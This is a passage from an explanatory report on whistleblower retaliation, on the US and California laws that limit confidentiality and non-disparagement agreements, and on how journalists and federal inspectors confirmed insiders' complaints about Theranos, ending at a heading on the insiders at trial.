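Surveys reach many more people, including those whose reports never made the news. The 2023 global survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US research and membership body, covered more than 75,000 employees in 42 countries, according to VCU's *Compliance Corner*. Among those who had reported misconduct, 46% said they had experienced retaliation, the same share as in 2020, according to the compliance writer Jaclyn Jaeger.

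*State of Ethics Compliance in Workplace* (2021) describes the retaliation that the Initiative measures as "perceived by employees". A worker who gets a poor review after complaining can reasonably suspect a connection, but she usually can't see how her manager decided. Some employees who said they had faced retaliation would probably have received the same review anyway, and others may have said they hadn't because they never learned why somebody else got a promotion. Jacobs would surely have called his demotion retaliation, while Henley would have said that he had demoted a difficult manager.

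Survey results can also change a lot within a few years. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), 44% of US employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, compared with 22% in 2013. The Initiative revised its surveys in 2017, so part of the increase may come from the change in method rather than from more retaliation.

In 2024, the accounting firm EY asked people whether they had faced retaliation for reporting a problem or seen someone else face it. Only 16% of employees said yes, compared with about four in ten board members, according to EY's *Global Integrity Report*. The 16% probably includes many employees who had never reported anything or known anyone who did, so it doesn't contradict the 46%. Board members may have said yes more often because more complaints reach them. They were also more likely than employees to have kept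 a concern to themselves in the previous two years (43% to 19%), although they have far more power to act on one.

Ethisphere, a company that assesses corporate ethics programmes, analysed 1.2 million responses from employees of 98 companies in 58 countries. Half of those who had witnessed misconduct had not reported it, according to its *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025). Of those who said they would not report misconduct, 59% gave fear of retaliation as a reason, according to the employment law firm Outten & Golden.

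Ethisphere's data come from companies that let an outside firm question their staff about ethics, which are probably better behaved than average. Even at these companies, internal reporting systems miss about half of the misconduct employees see. Managers therefore can't tell from a low number of complaints alone whether little is wrong or people are afraid to report.

### Who is missing from the figures

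Dyck, Morse and Zingales based the 82% figure on accusations that had become public and led to a lawsuit, so it does not measure the chance that an employee who reports fraud will suffer for it. They could not include, for example, an accountant who tells her manager about a false invoice, sees him correct it and keeps her job.

Retaliation can cause a case to become public, because somebody who has already lost her job has less to lose by calling a journalist and more reason to be angry. Suppose 1,000 employees report fraud to their managers, and the companies fire 100 of them. If 20% of those fired go public but only 1% of the others do, the public will hear from 20 people who were fired and 9 who were not. About 69% of the whistleblowers the public hears from would have been fired, compared with 10% of all the employees who reported fraud.

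Paid silence biases the figures in the opposite direction. If FTX had survived, its Whistleblower-2 would probably not have appeared in any study, despite losing a job and having good reason to complain. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the 82% could be well above or below the true rate for employees who discover serious fraud.

Famous whistleblowers also tend to have been right. A jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, and Cerebral admitted to the duplicate addresses. Journalists and researchers have much less reason to follow an employee who misread a spreadsheet or accused a rival out of spite. Because employers with a good defence rarely become well-known examples, dismissals look less justified on average than they are. But this lack of attention can also hide a common kind of retaliation, in which a company punishes somebody for an honest but mistaken report.

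None of these figures applies directly to startups. Dyck, Morse and Zingales relied on lawsuits by shareholders of large, mostly publicly traded companies. A private company has no daily share price to collapse after bad news, and often has only a few dozen investors, so a similar fraud might never lead to such a lawsuit.

Startups might retaliate more often than large companies, because a founder may control the board and the HR department may be one person who reports to him. Contracts and unvested shares can also keep employees quiet. But dismissal is a weaker threat to an engineer who can find another job in a week, as Susan Fowler did.

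The search of FTX's files avoids part of the selection problem because the lawyers who did it began with every severance agreement, rather than with people who were already famous. They found both Whistleblower-2, whose concerns nobody investigated, and Whistleblower-5, whom FTX may have had good reason to dismiss. They would still have missed employees who complained and stayed or who left without an agreement. FTX was committing an enormous fraud, so its own lawyers had more to hide than those at most startups. A similar search at an ordinary startup would be more informative, but companies rarely open these files unless a court makes them.

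## What confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can forbid

Most employers get staff to promise silence in the paperwork they sign when they join or leave, for far less than the millions FTX spent to keep people quiet. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) cites data showing that NDAs cover 57% of US workers and that 88% of firms use them for at least some staff.

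Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements often forbid much more than the law allows. For example, an employer generally can't forbid someone to report a suspected crime to the authorities. But most of the legal limits protect reports to authorities, not interviews with journalists, and an employee may not be able to tell from the contract which terms a court would enforce.

### An invented exit agreement

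Suppose a startup in California offers a departing engineer three months' pay if she signs the agreement below. The wording is invented, but real agreements contain similar terms.

| Term | Status | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Confidential Information" means all non-public information about the company, its products and its people. | Doubtful | It covers real secrets, such as an unreleased design, but also evidence of crimes. |
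| The employee will never disclose Confidential Information to anyone. | Partly enforceable | The company can stop her giving the design to a rival, but not reporting a suspected crime to an authority in confidence. |
| The employee will say nothing that harms the company's reputation, even if it is true. | Probably void in California, less certain elsewhere | California requires an exception for unlawful acts, and this term has none. |
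| The employee will get the company's written consent before contacting a government agency. | Void | The company could block a report about itself. |
| The employee gives up any award for informing a government agency. | Unlawful for SEC awards, doubtful for others | It removes a reward that Congress created to encourage reports. |
| The employee will not reveal that this agreement exists or what it says. | Doubtful | The company may keep the amount of severance pay secret, but can't stop her showing the agreement to the SEC. |
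| The employee will return all company documents. | Usually enforceable | Courts only sometimes excuse a whistleblower who keeps copies. |

The definition of confidential information matters most, because it determines how much the employee must keep secret. Sockin and colleagues quote a contract from the Weinstein Company, the film producer, that covered non-public information about the "personal, social, or business activities" of its executives, very little of which would qualify as a trade secret.

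Employers can already sue for defamation when someone lies about them, as the Financial Times' *The NDA boom is bad for both employers and workers* (2021) points out. A non-disparagement clause therefore mainly gives them control over true statements and honest opinions.

If employees had to ask for consent before reporting, the company would learn who was about to report it. A waiver of awards can also deter reporting, though less obviously. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases, which partly makes up for the risk to their careers. An employee who has signed the waiver can still report, but she takes the same risk without the prospect of an award.

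Secrecy about the agreement makes all its other terms harder to challenge. Former colleagues can't compare what they signed, and a reporter can't tell whether someone is silent because of an agreement or because they have nothing to say.

### When courts refuse to enforce a promise of silence

US courts can refuse to enforce a contract that harms the public, even if both sides signed it willingly. In a California case from 2000, a stockbroker had agreed to repay an investor's losses in exchange for strict confidentiality. An appeals court refused to enforce the confidentiality promise because it barred the investor from telling regulators about the broker's misconduct, according to Baker's *Court Strikes Confidentiality Provision in Customer Settlement Agreement*.

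Courts are less predictable about what a whistleblower may do beyond reporting to the government. BofI, a bank, accused a former employee, Charles Erhart, of breaking his confidentiality agreement. He had gone to federal regulators, but he had also told his mother, downloaded sensitive files to a USB drive and used his girlfriend's computer. Orrick's *Whistleblower's Ability to Breach Confidentiality Agreement* (2017) explains that the court protected his reports to the government but said only that public policy could excuse the rest, depending on the facts.

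Another whistleblower, Mary Cafasso, took confidential documents from General Dynamics, a defence contractor, to support a claim that it had defrauded the government. She admitted this broke her agreement and asked the Ninth Circuit to excuse people who take documents for such a case. The judges said her argument was not frivolous and might apply to particular documents, National Law Review reported, but they ruled against her. So an employee who copies files is much less certain of protection than one who describes what she saw. Adam Rosendorff would have faced this problem if Theranos had sued him over the emails he forwarded to himself.

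Employees who tell the public have even less protection. In a 1998 article in the Cornell Law Review, Alan Garfield found that courts routinely refused to enforce promises of silence in only a few narrow areas. He cited other scholars who had found no reported case in which a court released an employee from such a promise because the employer had no legitimate interest in hiding something of public concern. Congress and several states have since passed laws that fill some of the gaps.

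### SEC Rule 21F-17

An SEC rule, published in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids anyone to hinder a person who wants to contact SEC staff directly about a possible securities law violation. The ban covers threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The main exception is for certain agreements that protect lawyers' confidential work for their clients.

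The rule applies to private companies too. In September 2023, Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska, agreed to pay $225,000 because its separation agreements required some departing employees to give up whistleblower awards, according to the SEC (2023). Monolith neither admitted nor denied the findings. Willkie noted that the case concerned only 22 agreements and that none of them stopped the former employees from reporting to the SEC, so the award waiver alone was enough for the SEC to act.

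A company can break the rule without writing anything down. In August 2019, an employee of NS8, a private Las Vegas company that sold fraud-detection software, warned managers that it was overstating its number of paying customers. David Hansen, a co-founder, told the chief executive, Adam Rogas, and the two men cut off the employee's access to NS8's computer systems. Rogas fired the employee later that week. Hansen paid a $97,523 penalty without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC (2022).

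The employee had good reason to worry about the numbers. Rogas pleaded guilty to defrauding investors of more than $100 million, and a judge sentenced him to five years in prison, Brasseur (2022) reported. The SEC then added charges that he had impeded and retaliated against a whistleblower. By cutting off access to customer data, the two men had also made it harder for the employee to collect evidence for the SEC.

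Employers can also make departing employees state that they have not filed a complaint with any government agency. The SEC objected to this in January 2025 in a case against Two Sigma, an investment firm. An employee who had already reported the firm would have to lie, reveal her complaint, or refuse to sign and perhaps lose her severance pay. Two Sigma's total penalty was $90 million, but that also covered its failure to fix weaknesses in its investment models, according to InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M* (2025).

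Enforcement has slowed since then. In September 2024 the SEC charged seven companies in one day, and they agreed to pay a combined $3 million, according to National Law Review. After January 2025 it announced no settlement of this kind until May 2026, when the shoe retailer Foot Locker agreed to pay $148,000 over agreements in which about 148 departing employees had waived whistleblower awards. This was the first such case since Paul Atkins became chairman, according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026).

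The Foot Locker case shows that the SEC will still act over wording alone. The SEC knew of no occasion when the company had enforced the waiver. Pillsbury found the case notable because there was no apparent fraud or harm to investors.

But the penalty was only $1,000 per agreement, compared with about $10,200 in the Monolith case. Debevoise thinks the $1,000 figure may become a benchmark. If so, a startup with 22 unlawful agreements would pay $22,000, which is very little for a company that has just raised $100 million. Bad publicity and the cost of notifying former staff might deter it more.

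The rule covers only reports to the SEC about possible securities violations, so it wouldn't have covered Erika Cheung's complaint to CMS about inaccurate blood tests. But Theranos was using those tests to sell shares, so she could have taken many of the same facts to the SEC as evidence of fraud. In 2024, whistleblowers used the rule in a complaint to the SEC about the agreements at OpenAI, a much larger startup.

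### Immunity for revealing trade secrets

A whistleblower may have to reveal a real trade secret to explain what is wrong. In 2016 Congress created an immunity for this (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)). An employee, contractor or consultant is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law if she reveals the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include it in a court document filed under seal, which the public can't read.

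Congress based the immunity on an early draft of *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection*, an article by the legal scholar Menell (2017). He also recommended that NDAs tell employees about the immunity. The law now requires employers to include this notice in any contract governing trade secrets or other confidential information, though they can refer to a separate policy document instead.

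An employer that leaves out the notice can't recover extra damages or its legal fees if it later sues that employee under the federal trade-secret statute. It can still sue for ordinary damages, and it loses nothing if it never sues. A company that uses its NDA only to frighten people therefore has little reason to include a clear notice.

The immunity applies to claims under trade-secret law, but its text doesn't mention claims for breach of contract, so an employer might try to sue over the NDA instead. The courts' public-policy rule would probably protect a confidential report to an authority, but the employee would have to argue that the rule applies. The immunity also doesn't excuse someone who broke into files.

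It also doesn't cover giving a trade secret to a newspaper. The law allows an employee to reach an official "indirectly", but the disclosure must be made in confidence, which publication is not. The law took effect in May 2016, about a year after Theranos's lawyers accused Cheung of disclosing trade secrets. Today it would protect a confidential letter to CMS much more clearly than a conversation with a reporter.

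### Two laws that can protect public statements

Some newer laws limit these agreements based on what the employee reveals, regardless of whom she tells. The U.S. Congress' *Speak Out Act* (2022) bars courts from enforcing a non-disclosure or non-disparagement clause in a sexual harassment or assault dispute if the employee agreed to the clause before the dispute arose and alleges unlawful conduct. An engineer who signed an NDA on her first day can therefore tell a journalist that her manager later sexually harassed her.

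The law doesn't cover a promise an employee makes after the dispute begins, such as in a settlement with the company. It is unclear when a dispute begins. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, says it could be when the harassment first happens or when the employee makes a claim. The difference matters if a company asks an employee to sign a new NDA after an incident but before she complains.

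California's Silenced No More Act covers more subjects. Ifeoma Ozoma, who helped bring it about, left the image-sharing company Pinterest in 2020 after raising concerns about racial and gender discrimination. She told dot.LA that the company had pushed her out and that she could keep her health insurance and pay at the start of the pandemic only by signing a non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreement. Pinterest said it had investigated and treated her fairly.

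A few months later, Ozoma broke the agreement by publicly alleging racism and unequal pay. She then worked on the bill with Connie Leyva, a state senator. According to Reuters' *California bars forced non-disclosure clauses in severance agreements* (2021), Ozoma co-sponsored the bill, which became law that October. Few people are in a position to break an NDA and then help rewrite the law on it. She took a risk, because the act did not yet exist when she spoke.

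Since the act took effect in January 2022, California Government Code *Section 12964.5* has forbidden separation agreements that stop a former employee from revealing "information about unlawful acts in the workplace". That includes harassment, discrimination and any other conduct she has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful, even if she is mistaken. A clause that limits what she may say about working conditions must state this exception. The employer must tell her that she may consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so.

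Employers can still protect trade secrets, other confidential information that doesn't involve unlawful acts, and the amount of severance pay. The section also exempts some settlements of claims that an employee has already filed. But according to Perkins Coie, another part of the act bars settlement terms that hide the facts of a harassment or discrimination claim. Before 2022 that protection applied only to claims based on sex.

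The California law is the strongest of these protections for someone who wants to speak to a journalist, because it doesn't limit who may hear the information. But it may not help much with dangerous products. A court would have to decide whether misleading investors or selling an unreliable blood test counts as an unlawful act "in the workplace". The law doesn't apply at all if the company's conduct is legal, as when it rushes out a dangerous product that no safety law covers.

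### Why a void clause still works

An unenforceable clause can still keep people quiet if they don't know that courts won't enforce it. Most potential whistleblowers have never heard of the public-policy exception, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016), and judges apply it case by case. An employee would probably need to pay a lawyer to find out whether the clause binds her. If she told a friend at work why she wanted the advice, her manager might hear about it.

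Speaking out can be expensive even for someone who would win in court. Suppose an engineer wants to tell a reporter about a fault in her former employer's product. Her lawyer thinks she would win any lawsuit, but that there is a 5% chance the company will sue and her defense would cost $200,000. On average, speaking costs her $10,000 and earns her nothing. Like Tyler Shultz, she may also have to consider what the legal bills would do to her family.

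Sockin and colleagues cite an employment lawyer who advised companies to have all staff sign NDAs, partly to manage the company's online reputation. If an employee posted a bad review, the company could send her "a strong letter" with a copy of the agreement, and she might take the review down. More than 100 employers have sued the review site Glassdoor to learn who wrote about them. Most of the suits failed, but an employee who hears about them may still decide not to post a review.

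An NDA can lead people to withdraw public criticism even when the company hasn't sent a letter or taken any other action. Pariss Athena, a Black woman who had worked as an intern at a large technology company, described experiences of racism there on a podcast. Almost as soon as the episode came out, she remembered her NDA and asked the host to take the episode down.

Many contracts say that nothing in them limits an employee's legal rights, but this helps only employees who already know those rights. An employee who reads two pages forbidding her to speak to anyone, followed by one vague exception, will probably take the prohibition more seriously than the exception.

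### What happened when three states narrowed NDAs

It is hard to measure how many people NDAs silence, because companies that use them differ from companies that don't. On Glassdoor, where staff rate employers anonymously, industries with more NDAs get better ratings. Employees in those industries might be hiding bad experiences, or they might have better jobs.

Sockin and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by studying three states that changed their laws. California in January 2019, New Jersey in March 2019 and Illinois in January 2020 stopped employers from using NDAs to conceal various kinds of unlawful conduct, while leaving trade secrets protected. The 2022 version of the study uses more than 3.6 million reviews posted between 2015 and mid-2021.

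These states also passed other measures against harassment at about the same time, which could have affected ratings on their own. The study therefore compares industries within each state. NDAs cover about 70% of workers in professional and technical services but only 41% in construction, so if NDAs had been silencing people, ratings should fall more in professional services once the law changes. The study then subtracts any similar shift between those industries in states that kept their old laws, which makes it what economists call a triple-difference design.

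The final version appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2026. One of its authors works at the Upjohn Institute, a research organisation that studies employment, and the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) gives the main results:

- The average employer's rating fell by about 6%, mostly because of firms that already had low ratings.
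- Mentions of harassment rose by 24%.
- The part of the review for criticism got about 8% longer, while the part for praise stayed the same length.

These changes are modest. In the 2022 version, ratings fell by just under 5%, or about 0.16 of a star on an average of roughly 3.5. Only about 2% of reviews mentioned harassment, so even a 24% increase leaves such mentions rare. But the reviews were anonymous, so the people posting them had less to fear from an NDA. The effect on someone who has to speak openly could be larger.

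People probably became more willing to describe their workplaces, though workplaces might instead have got worse just as the laws changed. Reviewers also became less likely to hide details such as their job title, which suggests that they were less afraid of their employers. The 2022 paper attributes 20% to 30% of the effect to news coverage of NDAs, apparently because some employees learned from it what they could say.

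Posting a bad review is very different from exposing a dangerous product, and two other studies come closer to measuring the latter. Cheng and colleagues found that limits on NDAs led to substantially more workplace-safety inspections prompted by whistleblowers, according to *Building Human Capital*. In *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) compared the number of news articles about companies based in the same three states with the number about companies elsewhere. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* lists their study among those that found more negative public information from employees after the laws changed.

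The laws may also have done some harm. *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* (Chen, Ma and Zhang, 2026) covers over 50,000 venture-funded US startups between 2014 and 2022. After states weakened NDAs in harassment cases, startups hired fewer women and raised less money, perhaps because founders and investors saw a greater risk of lawsuits. More male managers left and startups promoted more women. If this is right, women already at the startups gained while some looking for jobs lost out. The drop in hiring would be a poor reason to bring back the old NDAs, since founders seem to have been avoiding women who might complain rather than preventing harassment.

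### How narrow an NDA could be

Companies need some confidentiality. A startup's only valuable asset may be a design that a larger rival could copy in a month. An NDA also helps in court, because judges often treat a written agreement as key evidence that a company took reasonable steps to protect a trade secret. A trade-secret expert makes this point in a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Does Google's Non-Disclosure Agreement With Employees Overreach?* (2017), but objects that much of what companies call confidential is not a trade secret. Employers also have to protect other people's information, such as patients' medical records.

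The startup in the invented example could replace its ban on revealing "all non-public information" with a list of what it wants to protect: unreleased designs, source code, customers' data and financial plans. It could then say plainly that the engineer may tell anyone about conduct she reasonably believes is illegal or dangerous, as long as she leaves out technical details that aren't needed to understand the problem. She would still have to return her documents. The company could drop the non-disparagement clause and rely on defamation law.

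At Theranos, an agreement like this would have barred Cheung and Shultz from revealing how the company modified other manufacturers' machines, but not from saying that a quarter of the quality-control checks failed.

An agreement that lets an employer suppress every mistaken warning also lets it suppress the correct ones. Still, employees can be wrong about what is dangerous, and their mistakes can do harm. Richard Jacobs had to retreat from serious accusations against his colleagues at Uber, and a startup could lose a funding round over a false alarm before it had time to reply. Defamation law is slow, and it doesn't cover honest opinions. When there is no urgent danger, a company could reasonably ask staff to report a problem internally first, provided that they may go to an authority at any time.

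If only one startup adopts the narrower contract, its former employees will criticise it in public while its rivals' former employees stay silent, and job applicants may conclude it is the worse place to work. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* describes this problem, which is a good argument for changing the law for every company at once.

The hardest cases are those in which an employee can't explain the danger without revealing the secret. Suppose a company's batteries catch fire because of one ingredient in a secret recipe. An employee could tell the public that the batteries burn and give the recipe only to a safety regulator, who could check whether she was right. That protects both the customers and the recipe, but only if a regulator has the power to act.

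## How journalists and regulators confirmed the Theranos complaints

By April 2014, Adam Rosendorff, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz had all told Theranos's managers that its tests were unreliable, but the public heard nothing about the problem for another year and a half. Even then, readers had only the claims of some former employees, which the company disputed. The complaints were confirmed in stages, as a reporter compared the insiders' accounts, federal inspectors demanded the laboratory's records, and prosecutors showed Elizabeth Holmes's own messages to a jury.

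### The complaint to New York State

Shultz was the first of the three to contact a regulator. According to Longreads (2016), he wrote to New York officials under an alias early in 2014, before he emailed Holmes. The officials ran a proficiency-testing programme in which Theranos was enrolled, and Shultz alleged that the company was manipulating the tests.

It made sense for Shultz to contact these officials, because he was reporting cheating in a programme they ran. But they normally saw only the results that laboratories sent them. If Theranos ran its proficiency samples on good commercial machines, as its former laboratory director Mark Pandori later testified, those results would have looked fine. To detect the cheating, somebody would have had to visit the laboratory in California. The alias protected Shultz but made it harder for the officials to judge whether he was in a position to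 know about the cheating.

It isn't clear what New York did with the complaint. Theranos continued to test patients until 2016, and the findings that did most to end the testing came from a federal agency, CMS. Theranos said in a statement on the CMS inspection that the agency had issued no findings on an allegation of proficiency-testing "cheating". A lack of findings wouldn't clear the company, because inspectors can leave an allegation unproved without rejecting it.

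### How Carreyrou checked the story

Rosendorff was the first source for Wall Street Journal reporter John Carreyrou. As laboratory director, he knew more than almost anyone about the faulty results, but relying on him alone would have been risky. He was speaking off the record, and he had been legally responsible for the tests he was criticising, so Theranos could have accused him of shifting the blame. Holmes's lawyers later made a very similar argument at her trial.

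Cheung and Shultz were much less responsible for the work than the director, and they had seen different parts of it. A personal grudge is a poor explanation when a director and two junior employees in different jobs describe the same failures. The three accounts were not fully independent, because Cheung and Shultz had taken their concerns to George Shultz together.

The dates on documents helped confirm the complaints. Shultz had emailed his complaint to Holmes about a year before he spoke to Carreyrou, so he couldn't have tailored it to a newspaper story.

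Trying the product was a less reliable check. *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (Colthurst, Yelovich and Volkar, 2023), which prosecutors filed when Holmes appealed, says that Holmes and Balwani learned of Carreyrou's investigation in the spring of 2015 and arranged for him to have a finger-prick test instead of a vein draw. Theranos had promised Walgreens that it would use vein draws for less than 10% of customers, but the share never fell below 40%. A reporter who got a finger prick and assumed it was typical would have formed far too good an impression of the product.

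Holmes and Balwani had already misled an investor in a similar way. The managing partner of the investment firm Partner Fund Management went to a Walgreens for a Theranos test and had blood drawn from a vein. They falsely assured him that Theranos had still run the test on its own device, and he had no way to see which machine analysed his blood.

### How Theranos pressed the newspaper

Theranos could guess who Carreyrou's sources were even if he didn't name them, because few people had known about both the failed quality checks and the complaints to Holmes. By May 2015, Balwani had texted Holmes the names Tyler, Erika and Adam, and she had replied "I know".

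Theranos threatened the sources and questioned Carreyrou about them, and Holmes tried to stop the story. The Journal published it anyway, even though Rupert Murdoch, whose company owns the newspaper, had invested in Theranos.

Holmes and Balwani meanwhile privately discussed some of what the company was denying. Balwani texted that Theranos should consider revealing that it had a large conventional laboratory, and predicted that "this will shock people".

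### What the Journal published

Carreyrou published the first article, "Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With its Blood-Test Technology", on 15 October 2015. He reported that Theranos's device could do far less than the company claimed and that the company ran most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines.

The Journal's sources said that Theranos used its Edison analyser for only 15 to 25 tests, according to *Unsealed Investor Suit Alleges Specific Lies by Theranos* (Parloff, 2016). A week later the company replied that in December 2014 it was performing about 80 tests with its own methods. That figure may have included tests on commercial machines that Theranos had modified. The Edison never ran more than 12 kinds of test, so even the Journal's sources had overestimated the number.

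Holmes also defended the company on live television and said that every test Theranos offered could run on the company's own device. In fact, the laboratory had stopped using the device on patients by July. Balwani texted her that he was worried about her similar remark about running all finger-prick samples on Theranos technology.

The article reached people whom the insiders could not. Partner Fund Management had invested $96.1 million in February 2014 after two months of checks. It alleged that Holmes and Balwani claimed during those checks that Theranos technology could handle over 1,000 test codes. The firm said in a lawsuit that it began to learn the truth only from the Journal. Theranos called the suit baseless and said the firm was relying mostly on statements the company had made after the investment. But the firm had asked Theranos directly about its technology, and apparently learned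 less than Carreyrou did from former staff.

Walgreens complained that it was learning things from the media, and Holmes wrote in a text that it was "posturing to walk away". But outsiders still had to decide whether to believe the company or the unnamed laboratory staff in the Journal's article. Someone had to examine the laboratory's own data to settle the matter.

### The federal inspection

Cheung wrote to CMS in September 2015, after Theranos's lawyers had threatened her. CMS inspectors arrived unannounced that month and finished their on-site work on 20 November. Staff from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had already begun inspecting Theranos on 25 August, according to FDAnews' *Theranos, Inc* (2015). Their first criticism was that Theranos had not listed its devices with the agency as the law required.

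Holmes and Balwani had boasted to each other that they could "run circles around" the FDA. Once the inspections began, they texted that things were going badly and urged each other to pray.

On 25 January 2016, CMS sent Theranos a 121-page report on its laboratory, which the agency had found out of compliance in five broad areas: hematology, analytic systems, the laboratory director, the technical supervisor and testing staff. CMS found that the faults in hematology, which covers tests such as blood-cell counts and clotting, posed "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety", its term for faults that have seriously harmed patients or are likely to. In Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'*, Jerry Yeo, who directed clinical chemistry laboratories at the University of Chicago, called such a finding highly unusual for a certified laboratory.

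*Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality* (Groden, 2016) reported that over six months, 81 patients had received hematology results without adequate quality control. This was the inspectors' most alarming finding, but it concerned a different part of the laboratory from the one Cheung had complained about most, since her main examples, such as vitamin D and thyroid tests, aren't hematology.

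A less famous finding fits Cheung's account much better. CMS cited Theranos for having no quality-control procedure for the Edison before 15 May 2014. Theranos replied with data from quality checks it said it had run before then. But according to CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), a letter to the company, Theranos didn't explain how staff had decided which checks to run, how often to run them or what counted as a pass. Cheung left in April 2014, so the finding covers her whole time there. It also supports her testimony that nobody had defined an outlier, and staff can't apply a rule consistently if the laboratory has never set one.

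### What an inspector can demand

A laboratory that CMS has cited must show the agency that it has fixed the problem, whereas a company can deny a reporter's claims or ignore them. CMS gave Theranos ten days to reply and later extended the deadline to 12 February. For each fault, the company had to supply documents showing what it had done for the patients affected, how it had looked for others at risk, what it had changed and how it would check that the change worked.

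Theranos replied by the extended deadline, and CMS rejected the answers. Some cited exhibits that the company hadn't included, and others promised audits without explaining how anyone would carry them out. In several places the company wrote that it had "not enough patient data available for meaningful analysis" but also that it expected "no patient impact", which it had little basis for saying without that data.

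The inspectors could also redo the company's comparisons and find problems that a reporter who had seen only its conclusions could hardly have discovered. In one 2014 proficiency test, Theranos measured troponin, a protein used to detect heart attacks, on a commercial machine for which the programme had no directly comparable laboratories. Theranos assembled its own range for comparison from other groups' averages, which CMS said was inappropriate. When CMS compared the company's five results with the range for all participants, four were unacceptable.

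CMS could also hold an individual responsible. After Rosendorff left, Theranos made Balwani's dermatologist, Sunil Dhawan, its laboratory director. Dhawan visited the laboratory twice and worked about ten hours in total that year. He had left the post by the time CMS rejected the company's answers, but the agency still held him responsible for every fault, Dark Daily reported. CMS also asked for contact details for every doctor and patient who had used the laboratory since January 2014, according to The Verge.

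Prosecutors said that in 2013 Holmes deceived visiting regulators by directing them along a route that passed only other manufacturers' machines. An inspector who had never heard of the Edison, Theranos's own device, would have had no reason to ask for a different route.

A grand jury later subpoenaed a working copy of the Theranos database that, according to Holmes, held all the company's patient results and quality-control data. The government received a copy it couldn't open, and four days later Theranos took the original out of service, which made the data impossible to recover. Holmes argued that the loss had deprived her of evidence. The trial judge blamed the deliberate actions of others, including the company's lawyers, rather than the government.

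### The voided results

Theranos first proposed to CMS voiding only some Edison results. Staff would take quality-control readings in batches of ten and calculate each batch's coefficient of variation, a measure of scatter. If it was above 30%, the company would void patients' results from that period. This rule was very lenient. If a sample's true value were 30, a machine with a coefficient of variation just under 30% would give about 95% of its readings between 12 and 48, and the company would have let its results stand.

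The new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, reviewed the Edison's data and decided that the machine was "unsuitable for clinical use". He told Holmes that it had detected a prostate protein in women, who should not have had it. He also found that the laboratory had several times reported patients' results after an Edison had failed its checks. Cheung had described a rule against using failed devices, so staff either sometimes broke the rule or got around it, as she said they did with the vitamin D test in November 2013.

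In March 2016 Theranos voided every patient result the Edison had produced in 2014 and 2015, between 50,000 and 60,000 results. Holmes's lawyers later said the company had done this out of caution, but Das testified that federal regulations required it. The Ninth Circuit said the evidence could support either view, and it accepted the trial judge's implicit finding that Theranos had not acted voluntarily.

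A voided result may still have been correct, because an unreliable machine can sometimes give the right number. The company itself concluded that there was a "possible patient impact" for every Edison test and that the size of the problem was unknown. With the database gone, nobody is likely to establish how many people received a wrong result.

### The sanctions and the closures

In its March 2016 letter, CMS proposed six sanctions. They included revoking the California laboratory's licence, barring it from Medicare and banning Holmes from owning or running any laboratory for two years, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Balwani faced the same ban. The Verge reported that CMS could also fine the company up to $10,000 for each day the laboratory broke the rules.

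Theranos could delay much of this by appealing, and would keep its licence in the meantime. But Fortune (2016) reported that CMS had not lost any such appeal between 2001 and 2010. Theranos said that it had made comprehensive corrections, that several experts had affirmed them, and that it hoped CMS would not go ahead.

In a letter dated 7 July 2016, CMS went ahead with the sanctions, ordering the laboratory closed and imposing the two-year bans (Fuller, 2016). Theranos appealed, but in October it announced that it would close its laboratories and blood-collection centres and lay off 340 of its roughly 850 employees.

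CMS and Theranos settled in 2017. CMS cut the fine to $30,000 and agreed not to revoke the company's certificates, while Theranos agreed not to own or run a laboratory for two years, according to The Scientist's *Theranos in Hot Water with CMS*. The fine equalled three days at the maximum rate, or a fifth of the $150,000 Theranos had paid investigators to look into Cheung and Shultz. The threat to the certificates and the ban on Holmes mattered much more than the money.

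### What Cheung's letter changed

CMS called its visit a "recertification and complaint survey". Laboratories must renew their federal certificates every two years, so an inspection was probably due in late 2015 even without a complaint. The word "complaint" shows that CMS was also responding to at least one report of problems. The timing fits Cheung's letter, though the agency did not name her.

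Her letter probably did more to change what the inspectors looked for than to bring them to the laboratory. The 2013 visit shows how little a routine inspection might have found, as does an earlier inspection of the company's other laboratory, in Scottsdale, Arizona. Inspectors found four faults there, including missing validation records for three instruments and humidity outside the acceptable limits, according to lecture slides from LSUHSC, a university health centre in Louisiana. None of these faults suggested that the company's own analyser didn't work, though the comparison is rough because the Arizona laboratory seems to have relied on other manufacturers' machines.

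CMS found that the laboratory had reported patients' results after quality-control failures, but it did not publicly confirm everything the insiders said. Theranos pointed out that the agency had made no findings on an alleged complaint that an employee had deleted quality-control data, or on an allegation that managers had told staff to keep testing patients despite signs of trouble.

CMS began its inspection weeks before the newspaper published its first article, so the article can't have prompted it. But Carreyrou's reporting did contribute indirectly, because Cheung wrote to CMS after Theranos had threatened her for talking to him. The publicity may also have made the inspectors more thorough in October and November, though it's hard to know. The FDA had begun its own inspection before both the letter and the article.

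The press had a much clearer effect on the fraud investigations. By April 2016, the Justice Department and the SEC were both investigating Theranos, which said their inquiries "began following the publication of certain news articles", according to KFF Health News' *Justice Department, SEC Launch Probes Into Theranos' Practices And Technology* (2016). Without press coverage, Cheung's complaint to CMS might have led to Theranos losing its laboratory but not to criminal charges against Holmes.

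### The insiders at trial

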